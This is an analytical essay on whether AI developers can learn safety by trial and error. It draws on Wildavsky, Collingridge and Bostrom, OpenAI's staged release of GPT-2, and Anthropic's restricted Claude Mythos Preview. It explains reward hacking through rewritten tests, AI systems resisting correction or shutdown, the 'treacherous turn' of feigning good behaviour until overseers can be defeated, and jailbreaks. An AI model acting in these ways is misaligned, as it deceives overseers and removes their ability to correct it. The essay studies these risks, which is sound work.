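# Learning from mistakes or avoiding them in the development of advanced AI

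## Trial and error, precaution, and what makes a mistake repairable

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can make their systems safe in two ways. They can put a system to use, see what goes wrong and repair it, much as engineers did with boilers, bridges and aircraft. Or they can take precautions by looking for faults beforehand and holding the system back until they are satisfied that it is safe. Most developers do some of both. People disagree about how far developers can rely on trial and error as AI grows more capable, because a powerful enough system might fail in a way that leaves nobody able to repair it.

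Suppose a shop lets an AI model handle refunds, and the model pays out on forged receipts. The accountant notices within a week, the shop switches the model off, and the supplier finds that the model never compared receipts with the sales records. The supplier fixes this, and the shop starts using the corrected version. The shop has lost a week of refunds, and the supplier has learned to run a test nobody had thought of. Now suppose the supplier's next model also keeps the shop's books and writes the report that the accountant reads. The same kind of fault might go unnoticed for a year. Would the supplier have learned enough from the first fault to prevent this one?

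### The loop of trial and error

Trial and error has four steps: build, observe, diagnose, and repair. People who recommend it often have building and repairing in mind, but the process can fail at any step.

Building something to try requires that its makers and everyone else exposed to it can survive its failure. Observing it requires that the failure be visible and that someone be looking for it, which is harder than it sounds. Cars were already on the roads in 1908, but the philosopher Croy (1996) points out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that nobody then had the foresight or the instruments to monitor what they would do to the air.

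Diagnosing a failure means finding its cause, which takes some theory of how the technology works. Without one, engineers can only treat symptoms. *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024) describes a habit of this kind in computer security, known as "penetrate-and-patch", in which a company waits for a break-in and then closes the hole the intruder used. Each patch works against the attack that prompted it but leaves the system open to different ones.

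Repair requires a remedy, the money to apply it and access to every copy of the faulty thing. It also becomes more expensive with delay. Bliss and colleagues cite a 2002 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which put the cost of correcting a software error after release at thirty times the cost of correcting it at the design stage. This is a reason to look for errors early, though it helps only with those that designers can find early. Repair also depends on the broken thing not resisting, an assumption so ordinary that engineers rarely state it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts AI with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to stay where it is. A capable AI system that pursued the wrong objective might have reason to work against the people trying to correct it,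 because correction would stop it from reaching that objective.

### Where a flaw gets into an AI model

The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers set these weights through training. They first have the network predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. They then train the network on tasks. People, other models or automatic checks score its answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, developers cannot find a fault by reading the code, as they could in ordinary software. They mostly have to infer it from what the model does, with some help from tools that examine the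 weights.

Before release, the developer runs evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Deployment, or putting the model into use, adds written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, filters that block some requests and answers, monitoring, and often connections to a web browser, a code repository or a bank account. Some developers deploy one system after another to learn from each how to make the next one safe, a practice they call iterative deployment.

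A design flaw is a fault in how an AI system was trained, instructed or safeguarded that makes it act in ways its makers did not intend. The flaw may lie in the training objective. If an automatic check rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, the model can earn the reward by rewriting the tests instead of fixing the program, which researchers call reward hacking. The flaw may also lie in the training data, for example when the people rating answers prefer to be flattered. Either kind of flaw can leave the model misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Safeguards can be flawed even when the model is not, for example when a filter catches a dangerous request in English but misses it in Welsh.

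Changes in a system's surroundings are easy to overlook because they may create a flaw without any change to the system itself. Bliss and colleagues give the example of MS-DOS, the operating system of early IBM personal computers. Its designers assumed that each machine would be isolated and have one user. That design suited its original purpose but became unsafe once people connected the machines to networks. An AI model that passed its evaluations as a source of advice is in a similar position once its owner gives it the password to an account.

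### Three tests of a repairable mistake

A mistake is repairable if and only if the damage so far is bounded, people can still change or withdraw the system, and they have time to do so before the next step.

Damage is bounded when it has a limit that the victims can bear. The shop can lose no more than the money in its refund account. If a model explains to a stranger how to make a dangerous virus, the damage has no such limit, because no one can make the stranger forget the explanation.

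Whether people can still change or withdraw the system depends partly on where it runs. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can switch it off, which stops the damage even before anyone understands the cause, but one that has published the weights cannot recall the copies. It also depends on how much people rely on the system. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who once did a model's work will hesitate to switch the model off, because those staff are no longer there to take over.

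Whether a mistake can be repaired in time depends on the pace of development. Suppose a fault takes two months to notice, one to explain and three to repair. If the developer releases a more capable system once a year, the repair is ready six months before the next release. If a new system arrives every four months, the successor is in use before the repair is finished, and may well have the same fault. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, may shorten the interval much further. It could also carry faults forward, because a flawed model that writes its successor's training code or scores its successor's answers influences how the successor turns out.

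### Three older statements of the dispute

The argument between trial and precaution is much older than the present AI industry, and it was liveliest over nuclear power and industrial chemicals. In April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter to the journal *American Scientist* defending risk-taking. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) took the accident as support for his view that mistakes are part of life and people learn by overcoming them. He used "trial without error" to describe the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against harm. That demand, he argued, would have stopped the steam engine. Meeting it also means ruling out an endless list of imaginable harms, when comparatively few harms actually occur. First models are rarely reliable, and with fewer trials, more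 of their faults remain uncorrected.

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) turned this into a theory of two strategies. Anticipation tries to prevent harm, while resilience is the capacity to recover from harm and come out better prepared. According to *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience needs less foresight and more general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, which people can use on unexpected problems. The two strategies compete for those resources. The article cites Peter Huber's calculation that a 15 percent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as well as removing every hazard from his workplace. It also criticises the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty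 about a serious or irreversible harm is no reason to put off preventing it, for assuming that prevention does no harm of its own.

Wildavsky's position was less absolute than his slogans. The sociologist Short (1990) writes in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that Wildavsky favoured anticipation where people can both predict a change well and know well how to respond, and leaned towards resilience where either condition was missing. Applied mechanically to AI, this rule supports trial and error, since developers predict the behaviour of new systems poorly and have few remedies they fully trust.

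Trial and error works, however, only if a failure stays within the part that fails. Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice", as Short reports it, says that a whole stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. When one company goes bankrupt, for example, others in the economy learn from it. Short notes that spare parts protect a system only when they do not all fail together. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, and therefore the same flaws, so a million copies are hardly a million independent trials. Wildavsky recognized the general problem and wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were ever about to dominate the energy industry.

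Short's other objection is that damage to the biosphere may build up for centuries and then pass a point beyond which recovery is impossible, so a society that waits to learn from that error will learn too late. He also doubts that rising safety shows the value of taking risks, because some of the improvement came from governments that monitored public health in advance. Much of Wildavsky's case still holds. Refusing a trial also does harm, including loss of life, and anyone who proposes to wait has to count that harm. But his case does not show that every trial is small enough to learn from, and Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes act to prevent large-scale harm.

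David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, agreed that error is unavoidable but was less confident that people could act on what they learned from it. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes its first half: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge uses the car as an example. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the car's design or use, but could not have predicted smog or the effects of leaded petrol. By the time governments could see these effects clearly, they could do little about them quickly.

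The reason is that a technology becomes entrenched. Other technologies are built around it, so changing it means changing them too, and people adjust their habits and investments to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that entrenchment is also political, because groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it and obstruct control.

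Collingridge's answer was to choose technologies in which mistakes are easy to correct. By his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage, which they can undo quickly and at little expense. This is close to the three tests above, except that it sets no deadline based on when the next system arrives. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features that he thought made technologies hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the space shuttle. The data centres that train the largest AI models have at least the last three. He also held that competition narrows the options, because rivals concentrate on improving the approach they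 share and stop exploring others.

Croy makes a good criticism of this advice. Making a technology easier to correct costs money, and a developer must decide how much to spend. That depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can know early on. In complete ignorance, a developer would have no reason to prefer the correctable design. Croy answers that ignorance is seldom complete. The electric car was new in 1990, yet people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908. He recommends that developers keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue, and shift their effort as their predictions improve. The dilemma therefore shows that developers lose some control by waiting for evidence, but not that the evidence always comes too late. For some technologies, there may be a period when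 people know enough and can still act.

Wildavsky and Collingridge both wrote mainly about harms that leave someone able to learn from them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered harms that do not. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. Victims can recover from an endurable harm or cope with it, while a terminal harm destroys them or cripples them for good. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Chernobyl, Bhopal and both world wars fall outside the category, and Bostrom thinks they are a misleading guide to existential risks. People formed their habits of dealing with danger from disasters that happened many times and left survivors.

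Bostrom concludes from this that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error." An error that ends everything leaves no second attempt, so people must foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before they have seen it happen. His first man-made example is the first atomic explosion, which some feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because people have to decide using the probabilities as they stand at the time. His list also includes superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Its makers might mistakenly give it a subsidiary goal as its final one. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, it could then turn the solar system into a calculating machine and kill the person who asked. In the terms used above, that is a design flaw in the objective, and it fails all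 three tests of repairability.

The argument is hard to fault logically, partly because it is true by definition that nobody can learn from an error that leaves no survivors. It does not establish which AI failures would be errors of this kind, or how probable they are. In 2021 Carlsmith roughly estimated a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. A critic published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies thought a disaster was much more likely to kill a substantial part of humanity than all of it. The bare possibility of ruin also cannot be enough to forbid a trial, because, as Wildavsky complained, there is no end to the harms people can imagine. Bostrom himself says that a risk is more serious when its probability is substantial and when action can change it.

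His argument also allows for learning along the way. The decisive attempt is the first use of a system so powerful that nobody could undo its failure, and it would come after many weaker systems whose failures people survived. Whether those failures teach anything about the decisive attempt depends on where the danger comes from. The lesson from a small failure is worth the harm if the danger comes from the same flawed objective that made a refund model pay out on forged receipts. But if the danger comes from behaviour that appears only once a system is strong enough to prevent its own correction, the supplier could study bad refunds for years and never see it.

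## From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos: releasing AI in stages in order to learn

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has based much of its safety strategy on the belief that developers can learn from weaker systems how to make stronger ones safe. It traces the strategy to GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019 and released in full nine months later. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a far stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and nine weeks later it released a model of the same class to the public. Both companies feared that people would misuse their models and hoped to learn something before a wider release.

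### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user typed. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and learned to predict the next word by training on the text of 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the quality of its samples unprecedented. However, users needed a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

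OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI was not sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment. It also knew that other laboratories could build the same thing, so withholding the model could at most give researchers some time to discuss what such models might do.

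Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language reacted largely negatively to the decision. Some thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected that the company had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

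In May OpenAI began to call its approach staged release, which means giving access to one system in steps, from weak versions to strong ones or from few users to many. OpenAI did both with GPT-2, releasing larger and larger versions to the public while selected partners studied the largest ones early. The table gives each version's size, as OpenAI later stated it, and the credibility score its text received from people surveyed by researchers at Cornell University.

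| Public release, 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

These scores are a good example of a lesson that carried over from one version to the next. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said readers found its text only slightly more credible than the August version's, so the last step seemed to add little danger. Other findings were more worrying. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be at least 99.9 percent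 accurate.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI also looked for actual misuse by watching websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. OpenAI found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the talk had declined by May. The search showed that amateurs were a smaller threat than OpenAI had feared, but it revealed very little about governments or skilled criminals, whose activity OpenAI acknowledged it could not see.

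It is hard to say whether withholding the model prevented any harm. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger language models before November. OpenAI continued its staged release partly to give the field a complete test case. It had learned that it could share a model with outside researchers under a legal agreement, and MIT Technology Review reported in August that OpenAI thought both the partnerships and the staging were worth repeating.

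The direct drawbacks were modest. Researchers and people building tools on the model, such as programs that complete a line of code, waited up to nine months for the full version. The staged release also hurt OpenAI's credibility. On the day of the final release, The Next Web made fun of the original warning with the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), and people were still bringing up GPT-2 when Anthropic gave its own warning seven years later.

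Staging mattered more for GPT-2 than it would for a model that stays on its developer's computers, because OpenAI published the weights at every step and nobody can recall published weights. Starting with the weakest version let OpenAI put off the riskiest irreversible step until it knew more. This works only if the developer can keep the unreleased weights secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI planned to offer as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

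### How staged release became a strategy

OpenAI turned this practice into a general policy in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that it had to keep learning by deploying less powerful versions of the technology, to limit the situations where developers have only "one shot to get it right". It wanted a "tight feedback loop", partly because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. This approach, called iterative deployment, is broader than staged release because developers also apply what they learn from one system to the next, not only to later versions of the same system.

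The 2023 policy had limits. OpenAI said it would change its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, and that laboratories might have to agree to slow down at critical moments. It also expected the last stages before very powerful AI to go quickly, even if the early stages went slowly. This is a problem for a policy of learning from each system before releasing the next, because laboratories would have the least time to learn when the stakes were highest.

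Two years later, OpenAI gave a fuller justification in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), which contrasts two pictures of the future. In the discontinuous one, AI leaps from solving toy problems to changing the world, so developers can only practise by treating today's systems with more caution than their power warrants. OpenAI said it had done this with GPT-2. In the continuous picture, which OpenAI now held, AGI is one point in a series of ever more useful systems, and people make the next system safe by learning from the current one. This picture relies on the continuity assumption, which is that AI grows more capable in steps small enough for lessons from one system to hold for the next.

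Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, so its caution was already iterative deployment and was not based on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly. He also feared that if the lesson of GPT-2 was that caution is a mistake, people worried about a later release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping".

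The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's announcement gave misuse as the reason for withholding the model and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. It also presented the decision as a trial run for harder decisions later, which fits the 2025 account a little better, but a company can sensibly practise for later decisions whether it expects progress to be sudden or gradual.

In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry" but credits it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which he counts among the most important things the company has worked out. Whether the worry was misplaced depends on what OpenAI could have known in 2019. The model turned out to do little harm, but OpenAI didn't yet have that evidence, and it held back the full version while it gathered some. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz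 defends the GPT-2 decision on these grounds in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that developers try a system in steps to find out whether a fear is justified while they can still turn the system off.

Altman also wrote that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that he expects periods when the company will have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

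### The argument for early trials

Taken together, OpenAI's three policy texts contain an argument with five premises:

1. Putting a system into use reveals faults that nobody foresaw.
2. Faults cost less to repair while systems are weak.
3. Lessons from one system hold for the next.
4. Society needs time to adapt to AI, and it adapts by living with it.
5. Holding systems back can store up a larger jump for later.

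If all five premises are true, developers should deploy weak systems early and keep deploying systems as they improve. But not all of the premises depend on continuity, and some are much better supported than others.

Few people dispute that use reveals faults that developers did not foresee. Users outnumber testers and try things that testers never think of. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from the people who wrote to it. Pranksters sent it offensive phrases, it began to post offensive messages of its own, and Microsoft took it down and apologised. Developers can learn from such episodes however fast AI is improving, so this premise does not depend on the continuity assumption.

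Learning from staged releases does not require the public to be the first to find the faults. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. OpenAI partly agrees. In its 2025 text, OpenAI allows for testing dangerous systems in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing the tools a system develops rather than the system itself.

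The claim that weak systems are easier to repair is also sound, within limits. A model that can only write text will usually do less damage than one that can break into a bank's computers. But the developer has to know that the system is weak. If capabilities jump from one model to the next, a trial that looks small may turn out to be large, so the claim depends on capabilities growing at least somewhat continuously. It also depends on how the developer releases the system. Mowshowitz would let developers be much bolder with models that run on the developers' own computers, since they can change or withdraw those models if something goes wrong.

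The argument's claims about very powerful AI all depend on the premise that lessons carry over, and this premise requires the full continuity assumption. Suppose that each version of the refund model is slightly better at writing financial reports than the last. The accountant catches the false entries in the first nine versions but misses them in the tenth. The model improved smoothly, yet the accountant's check stopped working. Mowshowitz argues that many of the most important changes will be like this. Greater capability can both defeat a safeguard and make its failure more dangerous, so the two are likely to happen together.

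A smooth trend can therefore make AI progress predictable without by itself making it safe. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, accuses OpenAI of confusing two meanings of "continuous". (Authors in this series speak for themselves, not for all of MIRI.) Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend they would have expected from past data. OpenAI seems to mean something closer to slow and manageable. Yet it also expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it more different from today's world than today's is from the world of the 1500s.

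Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a more practical objection to Nolan. He said iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time, but some of OpenAI's new systems may differ a great deal from the old ones. OpenAI itself calls the lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. That caveat is reasonable, but it weakens the essential premise of the argument for iterative deployment, which is that lessons from one model apply to the next.

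According to the MIRI response, OpenAI's plan also assumes that AI will become able to solve the alignment problem before it becomes able to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI does not know how to align a superintelligence, meaning how to make it reliably pursue what people intend, and hopes that increasingly intelligent AI systems will help to work this out. In 2023 it had said that its existing methods would not be enough, because they rely on human supervision, and humans cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Nobody knows how capable AI must be to solve alignment or to cause a catastrophe, or how far apart those two thresholds are. The response concludes that a company which thinks its product might cause human extinction has to show that it will not, and that OpenAI's text puts the burden of proof on its critics.

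OpenAI had at least admitted that the idea was unproven. It replies, in effect, that theory alone cannot settle such questions and that developers have to gather evidence from real systems. The MIRI author answers that science can also draw on existing evidence, and that nobody has a duty to run an experiment that might kill everyone. This seems right for the last and most dangerous trials, but it is a much less persuasive objection to testing weak systems, where the evidence is useful and the damage is limited.

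Whether society has time to adapt to AI depends on the pace of development. OpenAI hoped that the nine months of the GPT-2 release would help the public learn to distrust what it read, but governments usually need longer than that to write a law. Continuity helps them only if the steps are far enough apart for people to respond to each one, and releasing a system can bring the next one closer. ChatGPT's release gave society a chance to adapt, but according to Mowshowitz, its main effect was to start a rush of interest in AI and spending on it. That rush gave society more to adapt to in less time.

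Unlike the others, the last premise, that delay leads to a larger jump later, assumes that sudden jumps are possible and that developers can prevent them by moving steadily. In the 2023 text, OpenAI reported that many of its staff thought the safest course was to reach AGI soon but move slowly from there to more powerful systems. One reason was that if developers stop training large models while manufacturers keep making faster chips, whoever starts again can build a much larger system in a single step. The public can also see a sudden jump if a laboratory keeps improving its models in private and releases only the last one.

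The mechanism is plausible for pauses in training, but it has little bearing on release, because withholding a finished model from the public does not leave chips idle. Moving quickly uses up spare computing power only if it does not create more, and ChatGPT drew a great deal of new money into AI, some of which bought chips.

The argument for releasing AI in stages is strong for weak systems and hardly needs continuity there, but for powerful systems it depends on earlier lessons carrying over, which nobody has shown. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes from this that he supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but only if developers also use it to find out when to stop.

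### Claude Mythos Preview: full strength for a few

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic decided that it had reached a point of this kind, at least for one ability. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company as saying that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a group of technology and cybersecurity firms so that they could repair their own software first (Nolan, 2026).

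OpenAI had given the public a weakened GPT-2, while Anthropic gave a strong model to about 50 organisations that it trusted. A developer that releases a weak model widely can learn what ordinary people will do with it, including things that nobody planned. Giving a strong model only to trusted partners shows how much the model can do, but the developer learns little about how well its safeguards would hold against an attack, because those partners do not behave like criminals. Both companies were mainly studying misuse by people, and neither release was designed to find out whether the model would pursue aims of its own if it had more power.

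Anthropic had also observed the danger itself before any outsider used the model. Its decision to restrict Mythos Preview on that basis is an example of precaution working as its supporters say it should. The trial and error came afterwards, through Project Glasswing.

Many people doubted that the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. A month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some security specialists considered the alarm overblown. The most thorough outside check came in June with *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), for which the research organisation Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find. Epoch AI treated finding vulnerabilities (weaknesses in software) separately from writing exploits (working methods of using those weaknesses to make the software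 do something it should not).

Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and those two models were about equally good.

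The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on looking. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than the project's existing tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in developing exploits but an uncertain one in finding vulnerabilities, and that software makers would have to patch their products much faster if such abilities became widely available.

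Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability is a useful test of the continuity assumption. In November 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the hacking ability of AI models was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster rate, and that nobody could yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz did not think the model broke the trend after allowing for its size and the time that had passed, but he thought it had crossed a threshold at which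 hacking ability became frightening.

Both readings are a problem for anyone relying on lessons from the previous model. If Mythos Preview was a jump, defenders had about seven months less to prepare than they expected. If it followed a steady trend, that trend was enough to turn a manageable problem into one that required an emergency programme.

### What Project Glasswing taught, and what it cost

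The clearest lesson was that fixing vulnerabilities had become slower than finding them. In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that about 91 percent were real, but judged only 62 percent to be serious.

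By then Anthropic had told the maintainers of these projects about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. In the loop of building, observing, diagnosing and repairing, AI had made observation much easier, but the same few people still had to do the repairs. Anthropic might have predicted this, but it could hardly have predicted the numbers. It learned them while defenders were using the model, which was much better than learning them after a public release.

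In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic piece of public relations. He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that almost none of those it found had led to a patch. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic had a reason for secrecy, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, and it said that more patches would come within the 90 days that maintainers normally have before disclosure. Still, Schneier's objection reflects a real drawback of restricting a model, which is that outsiders cannot check the claims that justify the restriction. The company making those claims also benefits when people believe its product is powerful.

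Another drawback was that organisations outside the programme had to defend themselves without the model. The first group included few organisations from sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations on 2 June, many of them in these sectors. It said in the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that a general release would need very robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had yet developed.

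One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, describing it as a model of the same class as Mythos that it had made safe for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Nolan reported that at least 95 percent of sessions would not be rerouted, and Anthropic expected to block some harmless requests at first. The company had tested the safeguards for weeks before the launch, so the work must have been well advanced when Anthropic wrote that they did not exist yet. An outsider cannot tell whether the last tests went well or whether Anthropic settled for a lower standard than the one it had announced.

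On 12 June, soon after the public trial began, the US government banned access to Fable 5 and its restricted sister model, Mythos 5, by anyone who was not a US national. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it had to switch both models off for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government appeared to be acting on a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said that the method revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. During thousands of hours of testing before the launch, nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, though the company thought that somebody eventually would.

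Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the ban on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic restored access the next day. The episode showed that a company can withdraw a widely used model within hours if the model runs only on computers the company controls. But the withdrawal was blunt, since every customer lost access because of a flaw that may have been trivial. The safeguards also reduced customers' privacy, because Anthropic now kept their data for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks.

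These measures could only delay the spread of such abilities. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and some of them might release theirs without safeguards. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in models with published weights had already made the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless. That is too strong if defenders used the head start to fix serious flaws, as Mozilla did. But the benefit depends on how many flaws people fix before the head start ends, and when Fable 5 came out, the volunteers who maintain open-source software had been working through Anthropic's reports for about two months.

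## The argument that the decisive attempt cannot be repeated

When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, the model did nothing to prevent it. Those who most distrust trial and error have in mind a later system that could stop its makers from switching it off. If that system had the wrong aims, its makers might discover the flaw only when they could no longer fix it, so they would have to get it right the first time.

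### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known account of how this could happen. Suppose an AI system has aims its developers would not accept, and can work out what they would do if they found out. While it is weak, its best plan is to behave well, because otherwise the developers would retrain it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to defeat them, it no longer has that reason to behave well, and it acts on the aims it had all along. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

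This is a problem for anyone who treats a good record as evidence of safety. A shop's refund model might handle ten thousand claims correctly while an accountant checks every one. If an honest model and a dishonest one waiting for the checks to stop would be equally likely to produce that record, the record should not change the odds the shop gives to each. The checks do reveal more obvious faults, such as a failure to compare receipts with sales records. But a supplier that keeps testing and repairing the model could remove every flaw except the one that doesn't appear during testing, and the model would look safer after each repair.

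The story requires a lot of the system, which must have lasting aims of its own, understand that people are watching it, and keep up the pretence without giving itself away.

### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a broader argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that nearly all the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", his term for the decisive attempt.

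Yudkowsky would accept a system that did some enormously powerful and useful task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He expected that people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But in his view they have neither, because two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A careful developer therefore does not solve the problem by stopping at a weak, safe system, since somebody else will build the strong one.

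Yudkowsky accepted that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems first, but doubted whether it would still apply to far more intelligent ones. Developers cannot train a model not to kill people by letting it kill them and penalizing it afterwards. They have to train it where mistakes are harmless and hope that it still behaves well where they are deadly. He expected a far more intelligent system to have options that the weaker one never had, so that new problems would appear and some that had seemed fixed would return. Researchers can give a weak model a fake opportunity to escape and train it to refuse, but he thought this would fix its behaviour only in that kind of situation, and that the fix would fail in a much more intelligent system.

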